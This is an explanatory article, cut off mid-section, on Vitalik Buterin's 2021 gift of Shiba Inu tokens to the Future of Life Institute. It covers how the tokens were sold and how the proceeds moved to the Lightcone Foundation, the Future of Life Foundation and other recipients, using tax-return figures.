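# Vitalik Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift and the Future of Life Institute's endowment

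## The institute, the donor and the tokens before May 2021

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a large holding of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a token that had started nine months earlier as a joke about a dog. FLI, a small US charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, had ended 2020 with $2.36 million. It recorded the gift at $665.8 million. According to the tax returns gathered in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, FLI ended 2021 with $537 million, after losing $123.6 million on asset sales. In 2025, according to FLI's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million and used invested funds to cover spending beyond its income.

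### A charity run by volunteers

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, who went on to work at the AI company DeepMind; and the researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark. All five were still directors or officers when Buterin's gift arrived. They focused on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or suffers a collapse from which it cannot recover. They counted biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change among the possible causes, but the first substantial funding went to artificial intelligence.

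That money came from Elon Musk. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk then pledged $10 million for a worldwide research programme, which Galef (2015) announced on FLI's website in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Nearly 300 applicants sent proposals. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, named 37 winning teams, who were to share about $7 million over up to three years. Their topics included how a machine might learn what people want by watching them, how to make AI systems explain their decisions, and how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control. FLI reserved the programme's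 remaining $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising.

Musk had capped his share of this first round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that then shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, provided the remaining $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and decided that FLI would otherwise have to turn away good ones. They explained the decision in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a rare outside account of how FLI handled grant money while it still had little. Overall, they were impressed by how quickly FLI had put the conference together and by the strength of the review panel. But they thought the timetable was too tight and found that some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. FLI had also advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, which may have led some strong teams to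 withdraw. Open Philanthropy considered FLI's reliance on volunteers "somewhat risky in general", though it acknowledged that this kept expenses low.

The table shows FLI's finances from its founding until just before the gift, as it reported them on Form 990, the annual public return that US charities file with the IRS.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
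| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

Despite a $10 million pledge, FLI never took in more than $3.3 million in a year. This is partly because Musk's terms required it to pay out his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. But if the first $2 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million had both reached FLI in 2015, its income that year would have been at least $3.2 million, and it reported only $2.1 million. Some of the money must have arrived later or gone to the researchers by another route. The summary figures do not name donors, so they do not show which.

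After 2015, Open Philanthropy made five smaller grants of $100,000 to $250,000 each for FLI's general costs. The last, $176,000 in 2020, equalled more than a third of FLI's income that year. FLI reported no salaries in any of the seven years, though it may have paid contractors, whom the summary figures do not list separately. Its income over those years totalled $13.5 million. Buterin's gift, as recorded in FLI's accounts, was about 49 times that amount and would have lasted about 1,400 years at the 2020 rate of spending.

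### How US charities hold large sums

FLI is a public charity, which US tax law treats differently from a private foundation. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, pay a small tax on its investment income, and follow stricter limits on dealings with its own insiders. A public charity is exempt from most of these rules because it has many supporters. Under the most common test, at least a third of its support over five years must come from the public, and any one private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. A single gift of $665.8 million can make a charity fail this test, although the rules let it exclude an unusual and unexpected gift from the calculation.

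A charity with only one or two sources of money can still avoid becoming a private foundation if it is a supporting organisation, which exists to support another charity and keeps close legal ties to it. The Lightcone Foundation, which holds part of the proceeds of Buterin's gift, is a supporting organisation. A donor-advised fund, by contrast, is an account at a sponsoring charity. The sponsor legally owns the money from the day it arrives, and the donor can only recommend grants. Sponsors nearly always follow the recommendations, but they do not have to.

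An endowment, in the strict sense, is money that a donor gives on condition that the charity invests it and spends only the returns or some set portion. If the donor sets no such condition, the board can still decide to invest the money and draw on it for years. Accountants call such money "funds functioning as an endowment", and the board can later decide to spend all of it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes Buterin's contribution as "unconditional", which puts it in this second category. Buterin therefore left FLI and the organisations to which it passed the money to decide how fast to spend it.

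### Buterin's earlier giving

Buterin first proposed Ethereum at 20, and its success had probably made him a billionaire by 23, according to *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger of who owns what that many computers keep jointly, so nobody needs a bank to verify it. Its currency is ether. Anyone can also write a short program that creates a new token and records its owners on the same ledger. SHIB is one of many thousands of tokens made this way.

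Buterin had been giving ether away for some years. At the end of 2017 he sent $763,970 worth to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of machines much smarter than people. MIRI (2018) called it the third-largest single contribution in its history. A few weeks later SENS Research Foundation (2018), which studies the diseases of ageing, announced a $2.4 million donation from him. He had been an admirer since he was a teenager, when he read a book by its co-founder Aubrey de Grey. By May 2021 he had given MIRI more than $1 million. On 12 May he gave it another 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, which MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) called a surprise.

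None of these gifts went to FLI, but Buterin did have a link to one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, whom he thanked for comments on a draft of an essay published in July 2016. Buterin argued in the essay that people who design cryptocurrencies and people who worry about AI are working on much the same problem, which is how to control something clever and unpredictable with something simple and rigid. Cryptocurrency designers use code to control a crowd of human traders who look for loopholes in it. With AI, the clever thing is a machine, and humans are the simple part that has to control it.

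Buterin was also, by his own description, an effective altruist, part of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out where donations do the most good. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement, that he had "fully identified as EA" when he got the Shiba tokens. He had picked up the ideas from websites and had little to do with the movement's in-person circles around Berkeley, where AI was the overriding concern. He said he approached charity by half-following every sensible philosophy at once. When he gave the tokens away, he spread them widely, and the largest share went to global public health. He gave FLI hundreds of millions of dollars without having concluded that AI mattered above everything else. According to Malwa (2026), he says he backed FLI for its broad plan covering existential risks in general.

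### Half of all the SHIB in existence

A meme coin is a cryptocurrency whose price depends on its popularity, not on a product or income. The original is Dogecoin, which has a Shiba Inu dog as its emblem, and SHIB's makers advertised their imitation as the "Dogecoin killer". SHIB's creator has only used the name Ryoshi. *All Hail The Shiba!* (Ryoshi, 2020) presented the token on 2 August 2020 as an experiment to find out whether a currency with no leader, budget or staff could grow into a community that ran itself.

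According to Ryoshi, a friend from an Ethereum conference in Osaka wrote the program that created the one quadrillion (a million billion) tokens. Ryoshi said the friend put half on Uniswap with 10 ether and gave the other half to Ryoshi, who sent it to Buterin.

Uniswap is an automatic exchange. Traders swap one currency for another from a shared pool, and the ratio of the two currencies in the pool sets the price. Whoever fills a pool gets keys that allow them to empty it. This makes it easy to commit an old fraud called a "rug pull", in which they wait until buyers have put in real money and then take it all out. Ryoshi assured readers that the friend had thrown the keys away.

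The half that went to Buterin came with a similar assurance. Buyers of a new coin usually fear that its founders have kept a large stake and will dump it on everyone else, and SHIB's founders could say that they had kept none. The Defiant's *Vitalik Whiplashes Holders of SHIB Meme Coin and Sells Tokens for Charity* recounts that the project spoke of having "burned" these tokens. Properly burning tokens means sending them to an address for which nobody has the key, but Buterin had the key to his. Ryoshi presented this as a strength, saying "There is no greatness without a vulnerable point", and added that SHIB would thrive as long as Buterin did not "rug us". The same lines appear in the project's "woofpaper", a name that Fortune (2021) explains as a play on the white papers that introduce more serious cryptocurrencies.

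Anyone can send ordinary tokens to any Ethereum address, and the owner cannot refuse them, so none of this required Buterin's consent. On 13 May 2021, after Buterin had started giving the tokens away, Ryoshi conceded that the transfer had not been a "clean burn" and that Buterin had controlled half the supply "whether he knew (or liked it) or not". Ryoshi wrote in the same post that the keys to the Uniswap pool had also gone to Buterin. If so, the keys had never been thrown away, and both of the safeguards buyers thought they had depended on Buterin not using what he had been sent.

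It was a reasonable bet for a while. "He was expected not to sell because he doesn't need the money", an analyst at the exchange AAX told McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*

In a post of March 2026, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC summarised, Buterin gave a blunter explanation, that the developers of dog-themed tokens had sent them to him as marketing so they could point to his holdings. Ryoshi never described it that way, but the post of August 2020 lends Buterin's version some support. It closes with links to the transfers under the heading "Proof of Vitalik Ownership", and it includes an appeal to influencers and exchanges to promote SHIB for free. The project, which boasted of having no money, had to pay only a transaction fee to add the most famous name in Ethereum to its list of holders. The makers of other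 dog coins, among them Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, also sent Buterin tokens. Ryoshi may well have believed in the experiment too, and the ledger cannot settle the question because it records only the transfers.

### From a few thousand dollars to ten billion

SHIB was briefly popular in August 2020, but people then forgot about it, as Ryoshi admitted the following February. The fashion for "meme" investments revived it in early 2021. Small investors drove up the price of shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, then the price of Dogecoin, and then the prices of similar coins, including SHIB.

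At launch, Buterin's half of the SHIB supply was worth, on paper, the same as the other half in the Uniswap pool, which was 10 ether, or a few thousand dollars. McGregor and colleagues reported that 50 trillion SHIB had a market value of over $1 billion by 13 May 2021. At that price, half the supply, or 500 trillion SHIB, would have been worth more than $10 billion.

Nobody could have got $10 billion for it. Market depth is the amount of an asset that people can sell before their own selling pushes the price down, and meme coins tend to have very little. The launch pool makes the point in miniature. Uniswap works by keeping the product of the two quantities in a pool constant, so a pool of 500 trillion SHIB and 10 ether that takes in another 500 trillion SHIB must end up with 5 ether:

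500 trillion × 10 = 1,000 trillion × 5

If Buterin had sold everything on the first day, he would have received 5 ether, ignoring fees, for a holding worth 10 on paper, and the price would have dropped by three quarters. By May 2021 SHIB had far more buyers, on several exchanges, but he still held half the supply. Kris Marszalek, the chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb even 50 trillion tokens, a tenth of what Ryoshi had sent him.

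A charity records a gift of tokens at the number of tokens multiplied by the market price on the day they arrive, whether or not anyone could sell them at that price. FLI's $665.8 million figure was calculated this way. Buterin expected the institute to be able to sell only a small portion of the tokens, according to MEXC. It reportedly converted about $500 million worth.

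## May to December 2021: the gift and the sale of the tokens

Buterin needed the private key to the address that held the tokens before he could give them to anyone. A private key is a very long number that gives whoever has it control of an address. According to DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze*, developers had previously sent tokens to Buterin's everyday wallet, and he had quickly sold them. SHIB's makers instead used his "cold" wallet, which he kept off the internet for safety. He had split its key into two numbers on separate pieces of paper, so that a thief who found only one could not use the wallet.

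At least one of the papers was at his family's home in Canada, while pandemic restrictions kept Buterin in Singapore. Stockhead's *Buterin recounts 'insanely crazy' Shiba Inu story* reported this in June 2021, after he told the story on a podcast. According to MEXC, he said in March 2026 that he had phoned his stepmother and asked her to go into his closet and read out a 78-digit number. He then added that number to another 78-digit number from a paper in his backpack. He also bought a $200 laptop, set up a new cold wallet on it and moved his other funds, an estimated $1.3 billion, to that wallet, leaving the SHIB behind.

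Buterin was in a hurry because he thought the market was in a bubble. SHIB reached a record $35 per million tokens on 10 May, after the exchanges Binance and OKEx began to list it, according to Fortune (2021). CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021) put the peak at nearly $38, after a rise of almost 900% in two weeks.

### 12 May: the first sales and gifts

On Wednesday 12 May, Buterin began sending dog tokens to Uniswap in batches. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens* tracked the transfers on the blockchain. He sold 660 billion SHIB, 140 billion Akita Inu and 43 billion Dogelon Mars for about 2,400 ether, or just under $10 million, and withdrew another 13,291 ether from Uniswap's pools. That gave him 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million.

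He gave the ether away the same day. GiveWell received 13,292 ether, almost exactly what he had taken out of Uniswap. The Methuselah Foundation, which works on extending human lifespan, received 1,000, and MIRI unexpectedly received 1,050. CryptoRelief and a group that supports charter cities received 500 each. These gifts total 16,342 ether, so he must have added at least 600 of his own.

He also gave away some of the dog tokens without selling them first. Gitcoin, which funds work on Ethereum, received 49 trillion Akita Inu. The largest gift by far went to CryptoRelief. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Offloads All Dog-Themed Meme Coins as Covid Relief Charity* quotes the fund's count of 50,693,552,078,053 SHIB. Estimates of their value at the time range from $1.02 billion to $1.2 billion, depending on when the reporter checked the price.

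SHIB fell 33% after the donation, according to McGregor and colleagues, cutting the market value of the tokens in circulation by nearly $4 billion to $7.6 billion. Akita Inu fell 44% and Dogelon Mars 57%. Some of this reflected a general fall in cryptocurrency prices, since ether also lost 10%. But Buterin had sold less than 0.1% of the total SHIB supply, so the fall probably had more to do with traders' expectations. They had treated his half of the supply as gone, but now he was visibly getting rid of it, and a relief fund that needed cash held 5% of all the SHIB ever made.

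### 16 May: Buterin destroys most of the rest

Late on Sunday 16 May, Buterin burned about 410.24 trillion SHIB, worth $6.7 billion on paper. The NZ Herald published the exact count. In a note attached to a transaction, Buterin wrote that he was burning 90% of what remained in his wallet. The other 10% would go to a charity, "not yet decided", that shared CryptoRelief's aim of preventing large-scale loss of life but had a longer-term outlook. According to CoinDesk, he also asked the makers of new coins to send them straight to charities, because he did not want to hold that sort of power himself.

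If 410.24 trillion was 90% of the remainder, the 10% he kept back was about 45.6 trillion. The table puts the four parts together.

| What Buterin did with the SHIB | Date in 2021 | Trillions of tokens | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for ether | 12 May | 0.66 | 0.1% |
| Gave to CryptoRelief | 12 May | 50.69 | 10% |
| Destroyed | 16 May | 410.24 | 81% |
| Kept back for a longer-term charity | after 16 May | about 45.6 | 9% |

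The total is about 507 trillion, slightly more than half the original supply. The extra tokens may have come from Uniswap, because anyone who withdraws from a pool there receives both of its currencies.

Destroying two fifths of all SHIB barely moved the price. CoinDesk reported that it rose slightly to almost $19 per million tokens, then fell to about $16. Most buyers had never expected the destroyed tokens to reach the market, so burning them did not make the remaining ones scarcer than those buyers had already assumed.

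The longer-term charity was FLI. According to MEXC, Buterin said in 2026 that he gave half of the SHIB he could not sell to CryptoRelief and half to FLI. That is roughly right for the tokens he gave away, if FLI received the whole 45.6 trillion, but it omits the much larger amount he destroyed. DL News reports that he burned everything CryptoRelief did not get, which would have left nothing for FLI.

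FLI's published figures don't include the date its tokens arrived or the number it received. For 2021 FLI reported noncash gifts of $665,882,523, according to Intellispect, which reproduces the charity's Form 990 line by line. Buterin's tokens, booked at $665.8 million, account for practically all of that. Dividing their booked value by 45.6 trillion tokens gives $14.60 per million, a little under the $16 that CoinDesk reported on 17 May. The booked value is therefore consistent with a transfer of about 45.6 trillion SHIB shortly after the burn. But SHIB's price moved too quickly to determine the date this way, and a different number of tokens on a different day could have had the same value.

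### Why price times quantity overstates a large holding

An exchange such as Binance keeps an order book, which lists what people are offering to pay for a token and how many they want at each price. The price that news sites quote is usually that of the last trade, which may have involved very few tokens. Suppose a charity receives 10,000 tokens of a coin that last traded at $1, and the order book contains only these offers to buy:

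| Price offered per token | Tokens wanted | What the charity receives |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.80 | 1,000 | $800 |
| $0.50 | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.20 | 4,000 | $800 |

The charity records the gift as worth $10,000. If it sells as fast as it can, it gets $3,600 for 8,000 tokens and can't find buyers for the other 2,000. The quoted price is then 20 cents.

Akita Inu, another of the dog coins, was much harder to sell near its paper value. Gitcoin's tokens were worth $443 million on paper, but The Block estimated that selling them on Uniswap would raise only about $5 million, or roughly 1% of that.

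Buterin seems to have expected something similar for SHIB. "After you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it," he said in June 2021. He put the dog tokens at $7 billion on paper and said he was simply giving them to these groups in the hope that they would do good things with them. In a 2026 post quoted by MEXC, he recalled assuming that "surely they would cash out at most $10–25M". For FLI, that would have been between 1.5% and 3.8% of the booked value. His guess was sensible, since SHIB had just lost a third of its value on the day he sold a tiny fraction of his holding.

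But an order book shows only the offers open at one moment. Suppose the charity in the example sells 1,000 tokens at $1 and then stops, and by the next morning new buyers will also pay $1. If this happens every day, the charity has its full $10,000 after ten days. A patient seller's proceeds depend on how many new buyers arrive each day and whether they keep paying the same price. Selling slowly lowers the price less, but demand may fade before all the tokens are sold.

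SHIB had many new buyers in 2021. According to AMBCrypto's *India*, people put $870 million into it in the 24 hours after the US exchange Coinbase listed it that September. With that much money arriving, a holder could sell far more than $25 million worth of SHIB by spreading the sales over months.

### How CryptoRelief sold its share

CryptoRelief's sale is the better documented of the two. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had started the fund on 24 April 2021, when Covid was killing about 4,000 people a day in India. By 13 May it had distributed supplies worth $1.4 million. It now had to convert about a billion dollars' worth of a memecoin into money that hospitals could use.

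Every dollar the fund raised would come from somebody buying SHIB, and existing holders were frightened. One investor wrote on the volunteers' chat server that people were watching their life savings melt. The fund promised to convert the tokens slowly. Eric Wall, a Swedish cryptocurrency trader, complained instead that the gift had made a worthless token respectable. He told DL News that people would now throw money at SHIB as if Buterin backed it the way Musk backed Dogecoin.

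Wintermute, a British market maker, offered to sell the tokens at cost. A market maker is a firm that continually buys and sells on many exchanges, so it can find buyers and sell them tokens in small amounts. Wintermute's chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, thought the firm could recover half of the paper value at best, and he wanted to use the sale to test its trading algorithms. Wintermute sold the tokens in several batches, both on ordinary exchanges and on automatic ones like Uniswap. It paid the fund in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at one dollar.

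DL News saw the receipt, which was for $463,898,925. That is 45% of the lowest contemporary valuation of the gift and equals about $9.15 per million tokens. The last tranche, 10.14 trillion SHIB, sold in September for $76.2 million, or $7.52 per million. If the receipt covers every tranche, the earlier ones averaged about $9.56 per million. The sale took roughly four months.

Press reports in mid-October 2021 gave a lower figure, about $430 million, for what the fund had collected in all currencies. It had paid out about $36 million by then, so that figure may be what it had left rather than what it had raised.

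The money was harder to spend than to raise because Indian law restricts donations from abroad. Nailwal registered a company in the United Arab Emirates, opened an account with a bank in Puerto Rico and worked mostly through Indian charities licensed to receive foreign money. By February 2023 the fund had given $58 million to 60 organisations, including $15 million to UNICEF for vaccinations. It still had $41 million in the bank and $274 million in cryptocurrency, mostly USDC.

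CryptoRelief had also sent $100 million back to Buterin. Nailwal announced the transfer in January 2022 and said that Buterin, as "a non-Indian", could quickly put the money into riskier projects, according to CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022). Buterin used it for Balvi, his own fund for research on Covid and future pandemics. These four sums total $473 million, almost all of the $475 million that CryptoRelief received from Wintermute ($464 million) and other donors (nearly $11 million).

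### What FLI's tax return shows

In March 2026, Buterin wrote that FLI had cashed out "something like $500M". News sites interpreted this in three incompatible ways. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) gave nearly $500 million as the combined total for FLI and CryptoRelief. Another article on the same site, the one that quotes Buterin's $10–25 million guess, put each charity's total at about half a billion dollars. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift* said that FLI had sold no tokens and attributed the whole sale to CryptoRelief.

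FLI's Form 990 for 2021 rules out two of these. The table shows how FLI's money changed during the year, using the figures that ProPublica and Intellispect reproduce.

| FLI in 2021 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets on 1 January | $2,360,211 |
| Noncash gifts | +$665,882,523 |
| Cash gifts | +$4,647,936 |
| Investment income | +$2,559,652 |
| Loss on assets sold | −$123,558,439 |
| Spending | −$16,065,773 |
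| Other changes | +$1,237,357 |
| Net assets on 31 December | $537,063,467 |

The two kinds of gift add up to the $670.5 million in contributions that FLI reported. The "other changes" are the remainder, and probably reflect gains or losses on investments that FLI still held. Even without Buterin's tokens, the $4.6 million in cash would have made 2021 FLI's best year for donations up to that point.

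The loss on assets sold is the most informative line. When a charity sells something a donor gave it, it compares the sale price with the value it entered on the day of the gift. If FLI sold all its tokens, and if the whole loss came from selling them, then the sale brought in

$665.9 million − $123.6 million = $542.3 million

This is close to Buterin's figure. It is 81% of FLI's booked value, while CryptoRelief recovered 45% or less of the reported value of its tokens. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because reporters valued CryptoRelief's tokens on 12 and 13 May, near the top of the market, and FLI's booked value implies a lower price.

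Neither assumption is certain. The loss may include other assets. For example, if a trading firm paid FLI partly in ether and FLI later sold the ether for less, that loss would appear on the same line, and the SHIB itself would have brought in more than $542 million.

FLI may also have kept some of the tokens. At the end of the year it reported $78 million in cash and savings, $335 million in "other securities" and $123.9 million in "other assets", which the summary does not itemise. The other assets could include USDC, which would count as proceeds, or unsold SHIB, which would not. If they were all unsold SHIB at its booked value, the sales had brought in about $418 million by 31 December. The sales therefore probably brought in between about $420 million and $540 million, and even the low end is more than sixteen times the most Buterin had expected.

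FLI must have sold some of its tokens in 2021, despite the claim that it sold none. It began the year with $2.4 million, received $4.6 million in cash donations, and ended the year with $413 million in cash and securities. CryptoRelief has a receipt for $464 million of its own, so $500 million cannot be the total for both charities. Together they raised between $880 million and $1 billion.

FLI has not named the firm that sold the tokens, the exchanges it used or the dates of the sales. MEXC mentions a staged sale to limit the effect on the price, but the only firm it names is Wintermute, and only in connection with CryptoRelief. FLI paid $78,046 in investment management fees in 2021, a tiny sum for a sale of this size. The firm that handled FLI's sale may have charged almost nothing, as Wintermute did for CryptoRelief, or may have profited by buying the tokens from FLI at a discount. FLI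 also listed $1.5 million for unspecified professional services, which could include a commission.

The average sale price gives some indication of when FLI sold its tokens. If FLI had 45.6 trillion SHIB, it received between $11.30 and $11.90 per million sold, depending on whether it kept any. CryptoRelief averaged $9.15 per million. FLI may have sold faster, before the price fell to $7.52 in September, or it may have kept a small part of its holding to sell in the autumn.

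### Whether selling early was a mistake

SHIB rose sharply again in October 2021, and late that month it passed $80 per million tokens, more than twice its May record. CryptoRelief had finished selling the month before. Its last tranche, which brought in $76 million, would have been worth over $800 million on paper at the October price. Wintermute would have had to lose nine tenths of that value by selling in a thin market to raise less than $76 million. At the same price, all of CryptoRelief's original tokens would have been worth about $4 billion, and FLI's about $3.6 billion.

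FLI must have missed most of the rally too. Selling a fifth of its tokens at $60 per million would have brought in about $547 million, more than its estimated proceeds for the entire year. Either it had sold nearly all its tokens before then, or it was still holding whatever it had left.

In hindsight, selling early cost both charities a great deal, probably more than a billion dollars each if they could have recovered even 45% of the October value. This assumes the rally would have happened even if they had kept their tokens. By the autumn, buyers knew that Buterin had destroyed most of his tokens and that CryptoRelief had sold the last of its own. If the two charities had still held 96 trillion SHIB between them, about a sixth of all remaining tokens, buyers would have had to wonder when the charities would sell. At the beginning of November, a single holder moved $2.78 billion worth of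 SHIB to four new addresses, without necessarily selling any, and Fortune (2021) reported that this alone had brought the token's ownership under scrutiny.

Nobody running either charity could have known that SHIB would surge again in October. When CryptoRelief sold its last tokens, the price was about a fifth of its May record. The fund also had a reason to sell quickly because it was responding to an epidemic, although that reason looks weaker now that we know how little of the money it spent in the first two years. FLI had no such emergency, but on the day the gift arrived, more than 99% of its assets were in a single meme coin. Keeping the tokens in the hope of a second bubble would have meant gambling with nearly all of the charity's money.

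Waiting would have raised more money only if the charities had sold at the right time. A 2026 BitcoinEthereumNews article lists a SHIB price of $5.88 per million tokens, lower than either charity's average sale price. At that price, CryptoRelief's 50.7 trillion tokens would be worth about $298 million on paper, roughly a third less than Wintermute got for them in 2021.

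## 2022 to 2026: where the endowment is held and how much remains

At the start of 2022 FLI had $537.1 million, nearly all of it from Buterin's tokens. By the end of the year it had $11.6 million. A little over a quarter of the drop came from investment losses, and nearly all the rest came from grants to other charities. About half of the grant money went to two new charities run by FLI's directors. One of these, the Lightcone Foundation, now pays nearly all of FLI's costs.

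### FLI's accounts for 2022

The table follows FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, which FLI filed with the German parliament's lobby register.

| FLI in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets on 1 January | $537,063,467 |
| Donations | +$21,898 |
| Dividends and interest | +$4,357,514 |
| Losses on investments | −$150,826,323 |
| Grants to other charities | −$372,709,520 |
| FLI's own programmes | −$5,143,597 |
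| Management and general costs | −$1,185,936 |
| Net assets on 31 December | $11,577,503 |

FLI's investment losses in 2022 came to 28% of what it had in January. US shares lost about 18% that year and US bonds about 13%, so an ordinary mixture of the two would have lost much less than FLI did. The cryptocurrencies ether and SHIB lost about two thirds and three quarters of their value. FLI also gave away most of its money during the year. If it did so early, the losses fell on a smaller sum and the true percentage was higher than 28%.

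At the end of 2021, most of FLI's money was in the $335 million of "other securities" and $123.9 million of "other assets" on its balance sheet. Intellispect lists no publicly traded securities. On Form 990, "other securities" mostly means investments that don't trade on a public exchange, such as stakes in hedge funds and private companies. If the "other assets" were all ether and FLI held them throughout 2022, they would have lost about $83 million. If the other securities fell as much as US shares, they would have lost another $60 million. The total of $143 million is close to the real figure, but many other combinations would also fit. If the "other assets" were USDC, for example, they would have lost nothing.

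FLI lost $90.0 million of the total on assets it sold, according to ProPublica. The other $60.8 million must have come from falls in the value of assets it did not sell. FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left in December, so it had probably given most of the unsold assets to other charities after they fell in value. Including the 2021 loss on asset sales, FLI recorded $274.4 million of losses in two years, or 41% of the booked value of Buterin's gift.

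### Who received the $372.7 million

FLI has said the "vast majority" of the money went to a donor-advised fund and other nonprofits. Kindora, a website that helps charities find funders, lists grants from FLI's tax returns, but it combines several years' grants and gives the wrong dates. Grantable, a similar site, counts five FLI grants in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024, and lists most of the 2024 grants individually. Its totals for 2023 and 2024 make it possible to separate Kindora's list by year.

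| Recipient in 2022 | Amount | Purpose FLI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 | To establish the foundation |
| FLF | $25,025,000 | To establish and fund FLF |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | To improve the "informational ecosystem" |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | To launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation project |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 | Fellowships in machine learning |
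| No recipient listed | $180,871,303 | |
| Total | $372,709,520 | |

Neither site lists a recipient for $180.9 million, almost half the total. This money most likely went to a donor-advised fund, because FLI has named one as a main destination and none of the five listed recipients sponsors such funds. If the sponsor is American, FLI should have listed it on Schedule I, the part of Form 990 that covers grants within the US, and the entry must be missing from both sites. The money could also have gone abroad. Charities report foreign grants on a different schedule, and the public version usually gives the region but not the recipient.

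*2022 Grants*, a page on FLI's website, describes "some of" the institutional grants FLI awarded that year, including one to the Foresight Institute, which supports new technologies, and one to the AI Policy Hub at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither is among the five. Either FLI paid them through another organization, such as a fund sponsor, or the list of five is incomplete.

### The Lightcone Foundation

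The Lightcone Foundation is a Nevada charity that began in 2022. It is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, the California nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong.

Lightcone has no employees. All four of its directors in 2022 were also on FLI's board: Max Tegmark (president), Anthony Aguirre (secretary), Meia Chita-Tegmark (treasurer) and Jaan Tallinn. The only other FLI director was Viktoriya Krakovna. Lightcone told the IRS that only one of its directors was independent. This was presumably Tallinn, since FLI had paid the other three that year. Lightcone also disclosed a family relationship between its president and treasurer, who are married.

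Lightcone's first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, shows contributions of $162,587,667, all from related organisations. About $112.6 million arrived as publicly traded securities. FLI had owned none at the end of 2021, so it must have bought them or exchanged other investments for them during 2022. The remaining $50.0 million seems to have arrived as cash. Lightcone invested it quickly, and its cash balance on 31 December was $100. On that date it held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds. After a $10 million grant and a $5.6 million fall in the value of its investments, Lightcone was worth $147.7 million.

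FLI calls this sort of money its endowment, but Lightcone reported on its Form 990 that it held neither a donor-restricted endowment nor a "quasi endowment" (funds functioning as an endowment). It also classified all of its assets as subject to donor restrictions, although Buterin had attached none. Lightcone's donor was FLI, so the restrictions must have come from FLI. They may only limit the money to the mission the organisations share.

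Lightcone is a Type II supporting organisation, meaning the same people control both it and the charity it supports. It can hold and invest money, make grants and run programmes, and it is exempt from the payout rule and investment tax that apply to private foundations. In exchange, everything it does must benefit that charity.

On paper, the charity Lightcone supports is FLF rather than FLI. Lightcone told the IRS that the same people made up a majority of both its board and FLF's. Supporting organisations must also report whether they funded anyone other than the charity they support, the people that charity serves, or other supporting organisations of the same charity. Lightcone reported that it had done so in 2022, when its only grant went to Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It explained that the grant served the mission of FLF, "which has the same mission as LF".

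This helps explain why the mission statement that Grantable takes from FLI's return for 2024 begins "to support the Future of Life Foundation", even though FLI created FLF in 2022 and gave it $25 million. If FLI is now a supporting organisation of FLF, then FLI is on the short list, and Lightcone can fund it without having to explain the grant.

### The Future of Life Foundation

FLF starts new organisations and large projects, while FLI does research, advocacy, outreach and grant-making, according to FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation* shows that FLF received $25,025,000 from donations and $10,877 from investments in 2022, its first year, but spent nothing and had no staff. Aguirre was its president and Chita-Tegmark its treasurer.

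It has since helped to start Wise Ancestors, which works to conserve biodiversity, and the Windfall Trust, which plans how to share the wealth AI may create. Besides the $1.1 million launch grant in 2022, FLI provided part of the funding for Wise Ancestors, giving it $169,000 in 2024.

FLI and FLF remain closely tied. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list seven other nonprofits that have Aguirre, FLI's executive director, on their boards. They include FLF, Lightcone, Wise Ancestors, the Windfall Trust and Future of Life organisations in Europe and Asia. At the end of 2025, FLF owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other costs that FLI had covered, and FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consultants.

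### The fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation

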